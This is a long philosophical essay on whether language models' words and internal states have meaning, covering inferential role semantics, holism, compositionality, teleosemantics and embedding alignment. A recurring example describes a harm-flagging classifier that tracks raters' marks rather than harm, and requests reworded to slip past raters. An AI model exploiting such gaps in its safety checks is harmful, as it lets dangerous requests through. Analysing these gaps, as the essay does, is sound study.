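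The intentions in question needn't be conscious or easy to put into words. Sita's intention is just that her concept of the animal, not her concept of the equipment, led her to speak. Hattangadi and Schoubye give two main reasons for denying that a model has anything similar. The first is that a model encodes "bat" with the same vector whichever meaning is at issue, but this is true only of the first step. As Arai and Tsugawa explain, later layers adjust each word's vector to fit its context, so "bat" in a story about caves and "bat" in a report on cricket can end up with quite different vectors.

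Their second reason is that training only teaches a model to predict pieces of text. But the task a system learned from doesn't determine which internal states it came to use for that task. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model could have a "lightweight" intention to go along with its community's usage, of the sort we credit to small children, and that question does seem open.

Hattangadi and Schoubye also reply to Piantadosi and Hill that a model may follow the usual rules for "and", but so does an electronic component that outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1. Those 1s could stand for high voltage or a bright light. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if the items it joins can already be true or false. So a correct inferential role for "and" depends on some other part of the system having content.

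### Finding the match from structure alone

Defenders of structural match think that a rich enough pattern of relations among concepts can determine which objects they refer to. The best evidence comes from translation without a dictionary. One program learns from English text to assign each word a vector, a list of numbers that places the word in a space where similar words are close together. Another program does the same with German text. Neither is given any matching word pairs, but the two sets of points have much the same shape, so an algorithm can align them and produce a bilingual dictionary.

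Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if models had learned only how words relate within a language, and concludes that they must have learned more. That inference is doubtful because the algorithm uses only relations within each language, so its success may show only that those relations are very distinctive.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did the same for whole passages in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They trained a translator between the vector spaces of two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Different models give the same text completely different vectors. The training used a million texts for each model, with no overlap between the two sets.

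The translator has to meet several requirements. Its outputs must be hard to tell apart from the target model's real vectors. A vector translated into the other space and back must return to roughly where it started. Similarities must also be preserved, so texts that are close together in the first space should also be close in the second. None of these requirements specifies which vector in one space matches which vector in the other. When the team removed any one of the components it tested, the translator stopped finding the right matches.

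Jha and colleagues tested a translation by checking how close it was to the target model's own vector for the same text, compared with the model's vectors for the other texts in a batch of 8,192.

| From → to | Texts | Correct vector came first | Average rank of correct vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite → GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 99% | 1.2 |
| E5 → GTR | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 82% | 2.6 |
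| Granite → GTR | Medical records | 60% | 23 |
| GTR → E5 | Medical records | 1% | 1,414 |
| Granite → CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 35% | 227 |
| GTE → CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia answers | 0% | 3,233 |
| Random guess | Any | about 0% | 4,096 |

The first two rows show that structure alone can sometimes find a match, but the method needs a great deal of structure. When one of the models supplied only 10,000 vectors, the translator ranked the right one first 1% of the time, against 81% with 50,000. Training is also unstable, so the team kept the best of several runs. Translation to and from CLIP, the only model in the table that learned partly from images, was much less reliable. That is a reason for caution about using this method to connect words to visible things, even though CLIP was handling text in this test.

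### What one known pair adds

Psychologists had asked a similar question about people long before. Goldstone and Rogosky (2002), in *Using relations within conceptual systems to translate across conceptual systems*, contrast two theories of what a concept's meaning depends on: its connection to the world ("external grounding") or its relations to other concepts ("conceptual web"). They wrote an algorithm, ABSURDIST, that tries to match concepts across two systems using only the similarities between concepts within each system. In their simulations, these similarities were enough to find a translation. Outside information about the concepts also made the similarities more useful, an improvement that *Making Comparisons*, a page from Goldstone's laboratory, calls dramatic.

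A simple case shows why the two kinds of information help each other. Suppose two people each have the concepts COLD, COOL, WARM and HOT, evenly spaced, and we know only how similar each person finds any two of them. Matching each concept to the one with the same name fits these similarities perfectly, but so does the reverse match, which pairs one person's COLD with the other's HOT and one's COOL with the other's WARM. More detail about the spacing won't show which match is right. But if we learn that both people use COLD for ice, we can match the other three concepts as well.

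Most real systems of concepts are less symmetrical than this, which is presumably why translation without pairs works as often as it does. Even so, a few pairs can help a lot. Piantadosi and Hill cite work in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of colours, and other work in which a few examples were enough to align a model's structure with the world.

If we know only how similar cases are to each other, a scale from harmless to harmful can be reversed just as the temperatures can. One clear case at either end would fix the scale's direction, but not exactly where harm begins.

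### Two matching models can share a mistake

Jha and colleagues can check a translation against what the second model does with the same text, which doesn't require the second model to be right about anything. Suppose two companies train models on marks from the same team of raters, and each model develops a state that tracks those marks. The two states could match perfectly while both models miss every dangerous request that the raters missed.

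Søgaard distinguishes *weak* reference, which links a model's states to some other representation of the world, such as another model's vectors or recordings of brain activity, from *strong* reference, which links them to the world itself. The evidence from alignment supports only weak reference.

Søgaard answers Newman's objection that a structural match is too easy to find. The distances between a model's vectors are fixed, so most ways of changing which items they are paired with would break the match. This is a good reply if we already know which distances or similarities on the other side should count, as we do when matching two sets of vectors. But when we match vectors to the world, something has to determine which of the world's countless relations the model's distances stand for, and it's hard to see how the distances alone could do that.

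Landau and Keren (2026) make a similar point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* against the claim that large models become more alike because they are all approaching a single reality. They argue that two systems can organise their inputs in the same way without our knowing what any state in either system represents, or which of its responses are errors.

### DOG, or DOG OR HORSE IN POOR LIGHT?

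Landau and Keren trace the difficulty to Fodor's disjunction problem, which appeared earlier in the example of foxes that people mistake for dogs. Suppose that both dogs and horses in poor light activate the same state in a network. That state correlates better with DOG OR HORSE IN POOR LIGHT than with DOG. A second network that also responds to horses in poor light would agree with the first, but their agreement wouldn't show which of the two the state means.

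The most influential solution is *teleosemantics*, a family of theories associated with Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske. These theories hold that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. A stopped heart counts as having failed because it still has the function of pumping blood. In the same way, a state misrepresents when it becomes active without the thing it is supposed to indicate.

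On the classic versions, functions come from evolution, so these versions have trouble explaining how anything that didn't evolve could have thoughts about the world. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a human being. This Swampman would behave like a person but have no evolutionary history, so its thoughts would apparently be about nothing. Language models have no such history either. Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman would have no settled contents at first, but holds that it could acquire them by interacting with its surroundings, learning from feedback and keeping whatever led to success. Because learning and design can both supply functions, Shea's version can apply to a trained network.

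A robot might open a dog door whenever the state is active, and learn from whether a dog then comes in. When a horse in dim light sets the state off, the door opens and nothing enters. The robot kept this state and connected it to the door because of dogs, and horses explain only its failures, which favours the view that the state means DOG. The state's effects matter as much as what sets it off, so Landau and Keren recommend studying how the parts of a model use one another's outputs.

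Shea also explains when a structural resemblance counts toward what a system represents. The system must be sensitive to the relations between its own states, and the corresponding relations in the world must matter to what it is doing. The correspondence must also directly explain the system's success. Søgaard thinks language models meet these conditions, because models whose structure is closer to that of other languages or of knowledge bases tend to perform better. Frances Egan objects that what counts as a direct explanation seems to depend on which explanation we find simplest, and that our preference shouldn't decide what a state represents.

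### What the flagging state was for

Training gave the internal state that flags harmful requests its function by rewarding flags that agreed with the raters' marks, even the mistaken mark on the question about "killing" a computer program. Harm contributed to the state's success only through those marks. By the reasoning we used to assign the content DOG to the robot's state, this state seems to mean WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL.

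The company might object that it built the system to catch harmful requests, so catching them is the state's function. Søgaard notes a similar ambiguity about language models in general, since people train them on one objective and then select them for other abilities. The objection has some merit if the company acts on its purpose, for example by investigating injuries, listening to people hurt by bad answers, and retraining the model when the flags fail to prevent harm. Harm then helps to explain directly why the state survives in its current form. If the company looks only at the raters' marks, its good intentions do much less to make the state mean HARM.

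So it matters a lot what an external link connects the model to. Raters' marks do link the model's state to something outside it, but that something is the raters' judgement.

The word "harmful" may differ in meaning from the state. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model that learned the word from ordinary text can use it to refer to harm, because earlier users of the word did. The same model might decide what to flag using a state that means WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL. If it then writes "This request is harmful" about the question on killing a program, the sentence is a false claim about harm, much as Luke's is a false claim about Peano. A developer who checks only that the word refers correctly would learn little about which requests the model will flag.

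### What a theory of content has to deliver

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) asks what it would take to read a model's contents from its internal workings. He observes that most theories rely on two kinds of principle. Under *information* principles, what a state represents depends on what makes it active, so a state that responds to cats represents cats. Under *use* principles, it depends on what the state goes on to do, so a state that makes a system seek out cats represents cats. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use principles handle abstract concepts better but often allow several interpretations. Many theorists therefore want to combine the two kinds of principle.

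Researchers already combine the two. One team trained a network to play the board game Othello, then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to tell whether a given square held a black tile. A successful probe shows only that the information is present, so the team also changed the activity to the pattern for a white tile. The network then began to choose moves that suited a white tile, which is much better evidence that it represents the board.

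The same two tests would help interpret the flagging state. The informative cases are the requests that the raters misjudged. If the state stays inactive for a dangerous request in jargon but activates for the question about killing a program, it is tracking the marks. Researchers could then activate the state artificially and see what else changes. If the model starts to warn about injuries and suggest precautions, it is using the state more like the concept HARM than if it only flags the request.

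Chalmers adds that identifying concepts isn't enough, because a system in which KILL and HUMANS are both active might be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". We also need to know the system's attitude to what it represents, because believing that a war has begun is very different from having a war as a goal. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log" that lists a system's goals and judgements as they occur. For a model with a concept of harm, such a log would have to distinguish the judgement that an answer would cause harm from the goal of causing it, though both use that concept.

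## If every inference counts, can two minds share a concept?

People who hear that someone is a dentist usually infer that this person looks after teeth. They may also infer that the dentist is rich, but not that the dentist snores. Boghossian (1994) uses this example in *Inferential Role Semantics and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* to ask which inferences give a word its meaning. Looking after teeth seems to be part of what "dentist" means, while being rich seems to be just a belief people hold about dentists. But both defenders and critics of inferential role semantics admit that nobody has found a general principle for telling which inferences matter. External anchors don't remove the problem, because inferences still determine meaning at least in part under the theory.

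### From some inferences to all of them

Fodor and Lepore (1991), in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, describe how the lack of a principle seems to lead to meaning holism, the view that a word's meaning depends on all its inferential connections. The argument has five steps:

1. A word's meaning depends at least partly on the inferences it takes part in.
2. No principle separates the inferences that its meaning depends on from the rest.
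3. So its meaning depends on all of them.
4. No two people accept exactly the same inferences.
5. So no two people mean the same thing by any word.

A difference in what two people mean by one word also spreads to other words. Jackman, in *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, imagines that Peter infers "It tends to like cheese" from "It is a dog" and Roger doesn't. By step 3, they mean different things by "dog". Both infer "It is not a dog" from "It is a building", but because "dog" means something different for each, these are different inferences. So they also mean different things by "building".

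*Holism, Hyper-analyticity and Hyper-compositionality* (Block, 1993) explains why it would be damaging if every inference counted toward meaning. Suppose one hiker says "Rattling snakes are dangerous" and another denies it. They draw different inferences about snakes, so their words would differ in meaning, and the second hiker wouldn't be denying what the first one said. Nobody could change their mind about a sentence either, because its meaning would change along with their opinion.

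Fodor and Lepore themselves point out that the move from step 2 to step 3 is a slippery slope. We have no principle for deciding exactly how few hairs make a person bald, but it doesn't follow that everyone is bald or that nobody is. Similarly, some inferences might matter to meaning and others might not, even if we can't say exactly where the boundary is. So the argument doesn't prove holism, but a theorist who thinks that only some inferences matter still has to say something about which ones do.

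They also concede that a determined role theorist might accept the conclusion, so they rely more on a second argument, about how words combine.

### The trouble with brown cows

The second argument relies on compositionality, which requires the meaning of "brown cow" to come from the meanings of "brown" and "cow". Fodor and Lepore treat this principle as non-negotiable because it explains two striking facts about language. People can understand endlessly many sentences they have never met before, and any language that can express "John loves Mary" can also express "Mary loves John". The argument itself is short:

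1. Meanings are compositional.
2. Inferential roles are not.
3. So meanings are not inferential roles.

Their example for step 2 is a person who believes that brown cows are dangerous. This person infers "animal" from "brown cow" because "cow" supports that inference, and infers "not green" because "brown" does. But the person also infers "dangerous", which comes from a belief about brown cows and doesn't seem to come from either word.

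Hartry Field proposed defining a thought's role by how likely the thinker takes that thought to be, given each of the other thoughts they could have. Fodor and Lepore reply that this doesn't help. For example, suppose a farmer, Ann, believes that her district contains 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, with ten brown cows counted in both groups. She thinks nine of those ten are dangerous and nothing else in either group is. For Ann, the probability that something is dangerous is then 9 in 1,000 if it is a cow, 9 in 1,000 if it is brown, and 9 in 10 if it is a brown cow.

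Fodor and Lepore rest their case on the contrast between the two low probabilities and the high one, but Block rightly asks why a rule of combination couldn't take two low numbers and return a high one. A second farmer, Ben, makes their case stronger. He agrees with Ann on the number of cows, brown things and brown cows, but thinks the dangerous animals are nine black cows and nine brown dogs.

| Probability that something is dangerous | Ann | Ben |
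|---|---|---|
| Given that it is a cow | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Given that it is brown | 0.009 | 0.009 |
| Given that it is a brown cow | 0.9 | 0 |

The bottom row can't be calculated from the two rows above it, because the same pair of numbers would have to give 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben. If the roles of "cow" and "brown" contain only these simple probabilities, they don't determine the role of "brown cow".

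In *Brandom Beleaguered*, Fodor and Lepore (2007) raise a similar problem for the view that having a concept is a kind of know-how. Someone might be good at recognising typical pets and typical fish in the right conditions but have no idea how to recognise a pet fish.

### Retreating to analytic inferences

A role theorist could answer that danger is not part of the meaning of "brown cow", because only *analytic* inferences count, those that the words' meanings guarantee. The inference from "brown cow" to "animal" would be analytic, while the inference to "dangerous" would be *synthetic*, since it depends on what brown cows are like. Fodor and Lepore agree that analytic inferences compose, but they see two difficulties with this answer.

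The first is that the proposal looks circular, because it explains meaning through inferences that hold because of meaning. Boghossian (1993), in *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, replies that any sensible theorist would pick out the analytic inferences by some property that doesn't already involve meaning. This answers the charge only if somebody can find such a property.

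The second difficulty comes from W. V. O. Quine, whose "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) persuaded many philosophers that there is no principled line between analytic and synthetic truths. Quine argued that attempts to explain analyticity are circular because they appeal to synonymy or definition, and explaining those relies on analyticity again. He also held that people could give up any belief, however secure, if they changed enough of their other beliefs.

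Compositionality supports some analytic inferences without a theory of inferential roles. If the meaning of "brown cow" comes from the meanings of "brown" and "cow", then the inference from "brown cow" to "brown" seems safe whatever the facts about cows. But that inference depends on the structure of the phrase, while the inference from "brown cow" to "animal" depends on the word "cow". Compositionality doesn't tell us whether the second inference is part of the word's meaning or rests on a fact about cows.

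So Fodor and Lepore conclude that nobody can hold all three of these claims:

- A word's inferential role fixes its meaning.
- Meaning is compositional.
- There is no principled distinction between analytic and synthetic inferences.

This result also counts against the argument for holism. If there is a principled distinction, step 2 of that argument is false. If there isn't, and compositionality holds, then roles don't fix meanings, so step 1 is false.

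Fodor and Lepore do not say which claim to give up. If Quine was right, they think, the alternative to inferential roles is some kind of link between words and the world, which would probably lead to *atomism*. On an atomist view, "dog" could mean what it does even in a language with no other words. They admit this theory is austere, since it leaves linguists no relations of meaning between words to study. Jackman adds that atomism suits "dog" much better than "of", "quickly" or "unless", because it is hard to imagine anyone understanding those words on their own.

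### Do roles compose after all?

Ann is also prepared to infer "dangerous if brown" from "cow" itself, and Ben isn't. Block suggests counting such inferences as part of the role of "cow". The word then has different roles for Ann and Ben, which explains why the phrase "brown cow" also has different roles for them. Field's theory already has this result, because the role of "This cow is dangerous" includes its probability given "This is brown", which is 0.9 for Ann and 0 for Ben.

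Block generalizes this. He defines a sentence's role as the set of inferences that lead to it, together with the set that lead from it, and a word's role as the collection of the roles of all the sentences that contain it. We can find the role of "Water floats ships" by looking it up in the role of "water", so roles are bound to be compositional on this definition.

The recipe technically satisfies Fodor and Lepore's requirement, but it doesn't explain how people understand new sentences, which was the requirement's purpose. We can look up the role of "Water floats ships" only if someone has already put it on the list. Block accepts this and distinguishes two senses of "compositional". In the weaker sense, a theory is compositional if some function takes the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole. The stronger sense also requires an explanation of how people represent and use that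 function. Block thinks a theory of meaning has to be compositional only in the weaker sense, and leaves the explanation to psychology. This division is defensible, but it gives Fodor and Lepore much less than they asked for.

McCullagh (2003), in *Do inferential roles compose?*, offers a reply that a finite mind could use. The reply adds a restricted rule to the role of "brown". The rule lets a speaker replace "brown" with "dangerous" in a sentence that also says the thing is a cow. The speaker may then infer "Bertha is dangerous and is a cow" from "Bertha is brown and is a cow". Nearly all inferences have restrictions, so the rule is less contrived than it looks. For example, we can usually replace "brown" with "coloured", but not in "Nothing in Gerald's room is brown", since the room may contain a red chair.

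A thinker stores only a finite number of beliefs like the one about brown cows and can derive others from them, so the list of special rules needn't be endless. In a language with "if" and "and", no special rule is needed, because a speaker who accepts "If something is brown and is a cow, then it is dangerous" can reach the conclusion by ordinary logic.

McCullagh acknowledges that we could just as well attach the special rule to "cow", but sees no harm in that, because speakers would make the same inferences either way. Jackman objects that meaning would no longer pass only from simple expressions to complex ones, since the meaning of "brown" would depend partly on beliefs about brown cows. McCullagh answers that theorists who count every inference aren't trying to describe meaning in the ordinary sense, so they needn't respect all our intuitions about it.

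McCullagh's reply shows that roles can compose, but it does so by building Ann's opinion about ten animals into the role of her word "brown", so her word and Ben's have different roles. The compositionality argument therefore leads back to the problem of instability. Block agrees. He calls the instability argument the "Old Hat" and argues that the supposedly new compositionality argument depends on it.

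### Can a false inference help to fix a meaning?

Fodor and Lepore had another objection to moves like Block's. According to Block, their book *Holism* (1992) argues that if the meaning of "snake" included the step from "rattling snake" to "dangerous", then "Rattling snakes are dangerous" would be analytic, which they call preposterous. The objection assumes that if an inference helps fix a word's meaning, the meaning guarantees that the inference is valid.

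Boghossian argues that this assumption is false. Perhaps nobody can mean *dog* by "dog" unless they are prepared to infer "animal" from it. That wouldn't show that the inference is valid, because people can need a belief in order to have a concept even if the belief is mistaken.

Block borrows an example from Stephen White. On one Twin Earth, "water" refers to H2O, as it does here, but water is very rare. Most of what the inhabitants call "liquid" is a slippery, granular solid. They infer "liquid" from "water" as readily as we do, and the inference is just as central to how they use the word. But their word "liquid" refers to granular solids, so they are wrong when they say "Water is a liquid".

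This weakens the link between inferential roles and the analytic/synthetic distinction, because a theorist can hold that some inferences fix meaning without holding that any of them are true by virtue of meaning. This helps the theory, since there are too few traditional analytic truths to fix meanings. Block points out that "Cats are grown-up kittens" has an exact counterpart in "Dogs are grown-up puppies". If only these inferences counted, "cat" and "dog" would be distinguished only by their links to related words such as "kitten" and "puppy", which would themselves be distinguished only in the same way.

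In his 1993 paper, Boghossian also questions whether Fodor and Lepore can appeal to Quine at all. Anyone who believes that words have definite meanings should accept that some words are synonyms. If "vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, the inference from one to the other is analytic in at least a modest sense, because substituting the synonym turns it into an inference from "female fox" to "female fox". Causal theories have the same consequence. Fodor and Lepore themselves describe a speaker who has learned to say both "dog" and "shmog" in response to exactly the same things. On a simple causal theory, the two words would be synonyms, and "Whatever is a dog is a shmog" would be analytic. So if Quine had shown that there are no analytic truths, atomism would be in as much trouble as its rival.

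Quine's arguments may also show less than many philosophers have supposed. There could still be a difference between inferences that come from meaning and those that don't, even if people find it hard to tell which are which and later revise beliefs that once seemed certain.

Fodor and Lepore responded by claiming instead that Quine had shown there are no inferences a person must accept to mean what they do by a word. Boghossian replies that this assumes what they set out to prove, since inferential role semantics is the view that there are such inferences. If Quine had refuted it directly, the long argument about brown cows would have been unnecessary.

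I take Boghossian's reply to defeat the argument from analyticity, but it doesn't tell us which inferences fix meaning.

One suggestion, which Boghossian takes from Quine's remarks on logic, is that some inferences are so obvious that we would take anyone who rejected them to mean something else by the word. A translator who reports that a whole people accepts plain contradictions has probably mistranslated them. This test works for clear cases such as "and", but Boghossian admits that the general problem is unsolved and may have no solution.

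### Different roles, same reference

Block can use the two-factor theory to accept that every inference counts and still explain disagreement. A word's narrow role differs from person to person and changes with every change of belief, but its reference can stay the same. When someone who used to say "Toads cause warts" comes to deny it, the role of "toad" changes for them, but the word still refers to toads, so they are rejecting the same claim they once accepted.

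Each factor has its own use. If an announcer says that Bigbucks won the Kentucky Derby, listeners can all learn the same news, however differently they think about horses. To explain what the announcer does next, we may need to know how the announcer thinks about horses.

Fodor and Lepore ask what would keep the two factors together, and why a sentence couldn't have the inferential role of "Water is wet" but be true only if 4 is a prime number. Block replies that everyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, including Fodor and Lepore. That is fair, but Block's solution has a drawback. When Ann and Ben both say "cow", what they share is a reference, and on Block's theory their inferential roles don't have to explain why they share it.

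Jackman suggests that a word's role could determine its meaning without being its meaning. Fodor and Lepore tend to treat "role determines meaning" and "role is meaning" as the same claim, but their argument about brown cows counts only against the second. A student's final grade may depend on every mark in a course, yet one mark can change without changing the grade. In the same way, a word's meaning might depend on its whole role and stay the same through many changes to that role. If so, step 5 of the instability argument doesn't follow from steps 3 and 4.

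Jackman takes the details from Donald Davidson's work on interpretation. On this account, a speaker's words, taken together, refer to whatever makes the speaker's commitments true as far as possible. These commitments include inferences and past applications of words to particular objects. Ann and Ben disagree about ten brown cows but agree about a great many other things, so the best interpretation of each can assign "cow" to the same animals. "Brown cow" then applies to whatever is both brown and a cow, so the meanings compose even though the roles that determine them may not.

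Fodor's theory needs the same separation. As Jackman notes, a person's causal history with brown cows isn't a simple combination of their histories with brown things and with cows. The references compose even though the causal relations that determine them don't. If this is acceptable for an atomist like Fodor, it should be acceptable for a holist.

This seems the best of the replies, because it answers both arguments without a list of privileged inferences. But it doesn't guarantee that meanings stay the same. Jackman points out that if we decided to classify cows by their genes rather than their ancestry, we would probably have to do the same for horses, so changing how we use one word can change what another refers to. The reply also depends on Davidson's rule for getting from roles to references, and for the model trained on raters' marks, that rule may favour WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL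 over HARM.

Pessin's *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* (1995) grants that holism has the problems Fodor and Lepore describe in principle, but argues that it can avoid them in practice. People seem to communicate well enough despite their different beliefs. To explain how, a holist who identifies meaning with role would need to say when two roles are similar enough, but Fodor and Lepore deny that anyone has a workable notion of similarity.

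### Shared rules instead of shared habits

For Brandom, an inferential role consists of the inferences people ought to make, so two speakers who tend to make different inferences might still be bound by the same rules. A metallurgist knows far more than most of us about what follows from calling something tellurium, but we can all be using the same concept, which the metallurgist has mastered better.

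Fodor and Lepore (2001), in *Brandom's Burdens*, reply that this only replaces the question "Which inferences?" with "Which norms?" If one person thinks that we may infer "animal" from "dog" and another thinks that we may not, they disagree about the norms. But their disagreement doesn't show that different norms apply to them, since people can be wrong about what they ought to infer, and the same rule may apply to both. Fodor and Lepore's reply does lead to a better objection. Brandom counts the inference from lightning to thunder among those that give "lightning" its content, and whether that inference is good depends on the weather, not on anybody's rules. If grasping a concept meant mastering all such inferences, they say, only God would have any concepts.

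*Inferentialism and Some of Its Challenges* (Brandom 2007) distinguishes three strengths of inferentialism. *Weak* inferentialism holds only that a sentence would mean something different if all its inferential connections were different. *Hyperinferentialism* holds that inferences between sentences are enough to fix meaning, which Brandom accepts for logical words but finds very implausible for "red". Brandom defends *strong* inferentialism, which also counts the circumstances in which speakers properly apply a word and what they properly do as a result. For example, in a culture where white is the colour of death, people who see something white may be expected to avoid it.

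These wider roles give speakers more to share. Brandom and the physicist Ernest Rutherford had very different theories of electrons, but both would apply the word "electron" to a bolt of lightning, and both would avoid a bare high-voltage wire. In their 2007 reply, Fodor and Lepore object that saying "electron" during a flash of lightning isn't yet applying the word to the flash, and that failing to touch a wire isn't yet avoiding it. Applying and avoiding both involve having something in mind, which is what the theory was supposed to explain. This objection has less force against Brandom, who never claimed to explain meaning without norms, than against anyone who wants to explain it entirely in terms of noises and movements.

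They also dispute Brandom's suggestion that each new law of nature changes our concepts. They say that whoever discovered the specific gravity of water learned something about water and didn't replace the concept WATER with a new one. A theory on which every discovery changes what we are talking about has trouble explaining what the discovery was about.

Most people on both sides assume that, on an inferential theory, communication is possible only with an analytic/synthetic distinction. Whiting explains in *Meaning holism and De Re Ascription* that Brandom tries to do without one. In Brandom's view, speakers who understand each other needn't have the same meaning in mind, but they do need the practical ability to keep track of how the same words fit into other people's different sets of beliefs. Fodor and Lepore find this absurd, because communication seems to consist of one person saying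 what they think and another understanding it. Brandom's account may describe real conversations quite well, but it gives up on explaining how speakers could share exactly the same meaning.

Michael Dummett proposed a compromise known as *molecularism*, on which a concept's content depends only on a small cluster of inferences. Fodor and Lepore answer that we need the analytic/synthetic distinction to say which inferences belong to the cluster. If Boghossian is right, a molecularist needs some boundary, but the inferences inside it don't have to be analytic.

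Brandom has also tried to show that meanings can be learnable without being compositional. In his *incompatibility semantics*, a sentence's meaning depends on which other sentences it rules out. He accepts that the theory is holistic, but claims that one can still work out the meanings of complex sentences step by step. Fermüller and Hafner (2022), in *Revisiting Brandom's Incompatibility Semantics*, argue that this claim rests on an assumption that conflicts with his intended uses of the theory. For ordinary language, then, McCullagh's finite rules and Jackman's separation of role from reference are safer answers to the compositionality argument.

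### What a training update would change

Suppose the company that built the flagging model teaches it that a common solvent is poisonous. The model learns to infer "harmful" from a request to put the solvent in someone's drink. If every inference counts, and a concept's content is its role, this lesson has given the model a new concept of harm and changed every concept connected with it, just as Peter's opinion about dogs and cheese changed his concept of a building. Real training changes even more, because each update usually adjusts a great many of the network's internal settings, which the model also uses to reason about other subjects.

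The company would want to say that the old model was wrong about the solvent and the new one is right. On this strict view, it can't say so, because the two models don't disagree about anything. The raters also couldn't correct the model's judgements of harm, since they and the model would be talking about different things.

Enriching the role would make the problem worse. If a concept's role consisted of separate yes-or-no inferences, and a person and a model had a 99% chance of agreeing about each one, independently of the others, they would have about a 90% chance of agreeing about all of 10 inferences (0.99 to the power of 10). The chance would fall to 37% with 100 inferences and to about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. Real inferences aren't independent, so the exact figures mean little, but each inference added to exclude rival interpretations also gives the model's concept another chance to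 differ from the human one.

Block and Jackman can both avoid this result. If "harmful" refers to the same requests before and after the lesson about the solvent, the company can say that the model has learned something new about harm. But then the number of inferences that a person and a model share is a poor measure of whether they share a concept, because they might disagree about many chemicals and still mean the same thing by "harmful".

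A single inference can matter much more. Suppose the company trains the model to stop calling a request harmful whenever someone rewords it so that the raters let it through. This training may change fewer of the model's answers than a course in toxicology would, but it removes one of the inferences that distinguish HARM from WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL. If a model consistently reasoned this way, then by Boghossian's test of obviousness we would have good grounds to doubt that it meant harm by "harmful" at all.

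## Can similarity of role replace sameness of meaning?

If every inference counts towards meaning, no two people have exactly the same concept of anything. Many role theorists, including Harman and Block, have replied that people need only similar concepts. Two hikers who disagree about rattling snakes still agree about most of what follows from calling something a snake, and that may be enough for a conversation. Likewise, a model's concept of harm might be close enough to ours without being identical.

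In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) object that similarity can't replace sameness in a theory of meaning, and that nobody knows how to measure similarity.

### What similar meanings can't explain

"Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. Suppose that "is dead" stood for a range of properties that merely resemble being dead, such as lying in a coma on one's deathbed. A theory that allowed this would wrongly count "Nixon is dead" as true when Nixon was in a coma but still alive.

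Explanations of behaviour face a similar problem. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells diamonds will tend to go there. The explanation fails if the person believes only that the shop sells imitation diamonds, even though manufacturers make those as similar to diamonds as they can. Two landscapes may also look very much alike when only one has a hungry tiger in it. Fodor and Lepore's general point is that any two things are similar in some respect, and which respect it is can matter a great deal.

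Similarity may also be lost when words combine into sentences. A translator's finite dictionary has to work for endlessly many sentences, so whatever relation holds between the paired words must also hold between the sentences built from them. Fodor and Lepore think sameness of meaning carries over in this way but similarity generally doesn't.

The example about Nixon doesn't count against a theorist who keeps reference fixed. On Block's two-factor theory, "dead" refers to the same property for everyone, though its narrow role is only similar from person to person. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge in a footnote that the published proposals they know of don't replace sameness of reference with similarity. The diamond example is harder for Block, because he uses narrow roles to explain behaviour. He could accept approximate predictions, but he would then have to say which differences in role are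 safe to ignore. HARM and WHAT RATERS MARK AS HARMFUL are similar by almost any measure, but someone trying to get a dangerous request past the raters cares only about the cases where they differ.

### Churchland's space of neural activity

Fodor and Lepore directed their doubts about measurement at Paul Churchland, who had proposed using neural networks to measure similarity of meaning. When a simple network processes a picture, the units in its middle, or *hidden*, layer become active to different degrees. We can treat those degrees as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis for each unit. In Churchland's *state-space semantics*, a concept corresponds to a position or region in such a space, and nearby points are similar in content.

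Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes one of Churchland's examples, a network with 256 hidden units that learned to recognise eleven people's faces. Pictures of faces produced points in one region of the network's activation space, and other pictures produced points elsewhere. The face region was divided into male and female parts.

Churchland at first located a concept by its position in a space whose axes each stood for a feature. Fodor and Lepore objected that this lets us compare two minds only if their spaces have the same axes. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your concept of Nebraska has a position on a scale of closeness to Guadalajara, and mine doesn't. The geometry doesn't determine how much this difference matters. Even two people with the same axes may weight them differently.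 For example, one may think that being well read matters more for philosophers than for engineers, while the other thinks the reverse.

They also asked what gives an axis its meaning. If the axis for redness gets its meaning from its place in another space, we can ask the same question about the axes of that space, and so on without end. If it gets its meaning from a causal link to red things, then DOG could likewise get its meaning from a causal link to dogs, and we would not need the space to explain meaning.

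### Comparing distances instead of axes

By 1998 Churchland had changed his account so that a point's content depended on its position relative to other points, and not on the axes. He relied on a method from Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, which has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the hidden activity that each input produces.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of the resulting points. For m inputs there are m(m − 1)/2 distances.
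3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

We can try this on three requests, using one network with two hidden units and another with three.

| Request | Activity in network A | Activity in network B |
|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 5) |
| Poem | (3, 0) | (2, 3, 7) |
| Poisoning a dog | (0, 6) | (5, 3, 1) |

No unit in A behaves like any unit in B, and the networks have different numbers of units. But in both networks, the bread request is a distance of 3 from the poem request and 6 from the poison request, and the poem request is about 6.7 from the poison request. The two lists of distances are identical, so their correlation is 1. It would still be 1 if we doubled every number for network B, because correlation doesn't depend on overall scale.

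Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different networks different "senses" by encoding the samples in four ways. Three used measurements of reflected light, written as decimals, as binary digits or as smooth bumps of activity. The fourth used only the sample's serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples were numbered colour by colour. In a second experiment, they also varied the number of hidden units.

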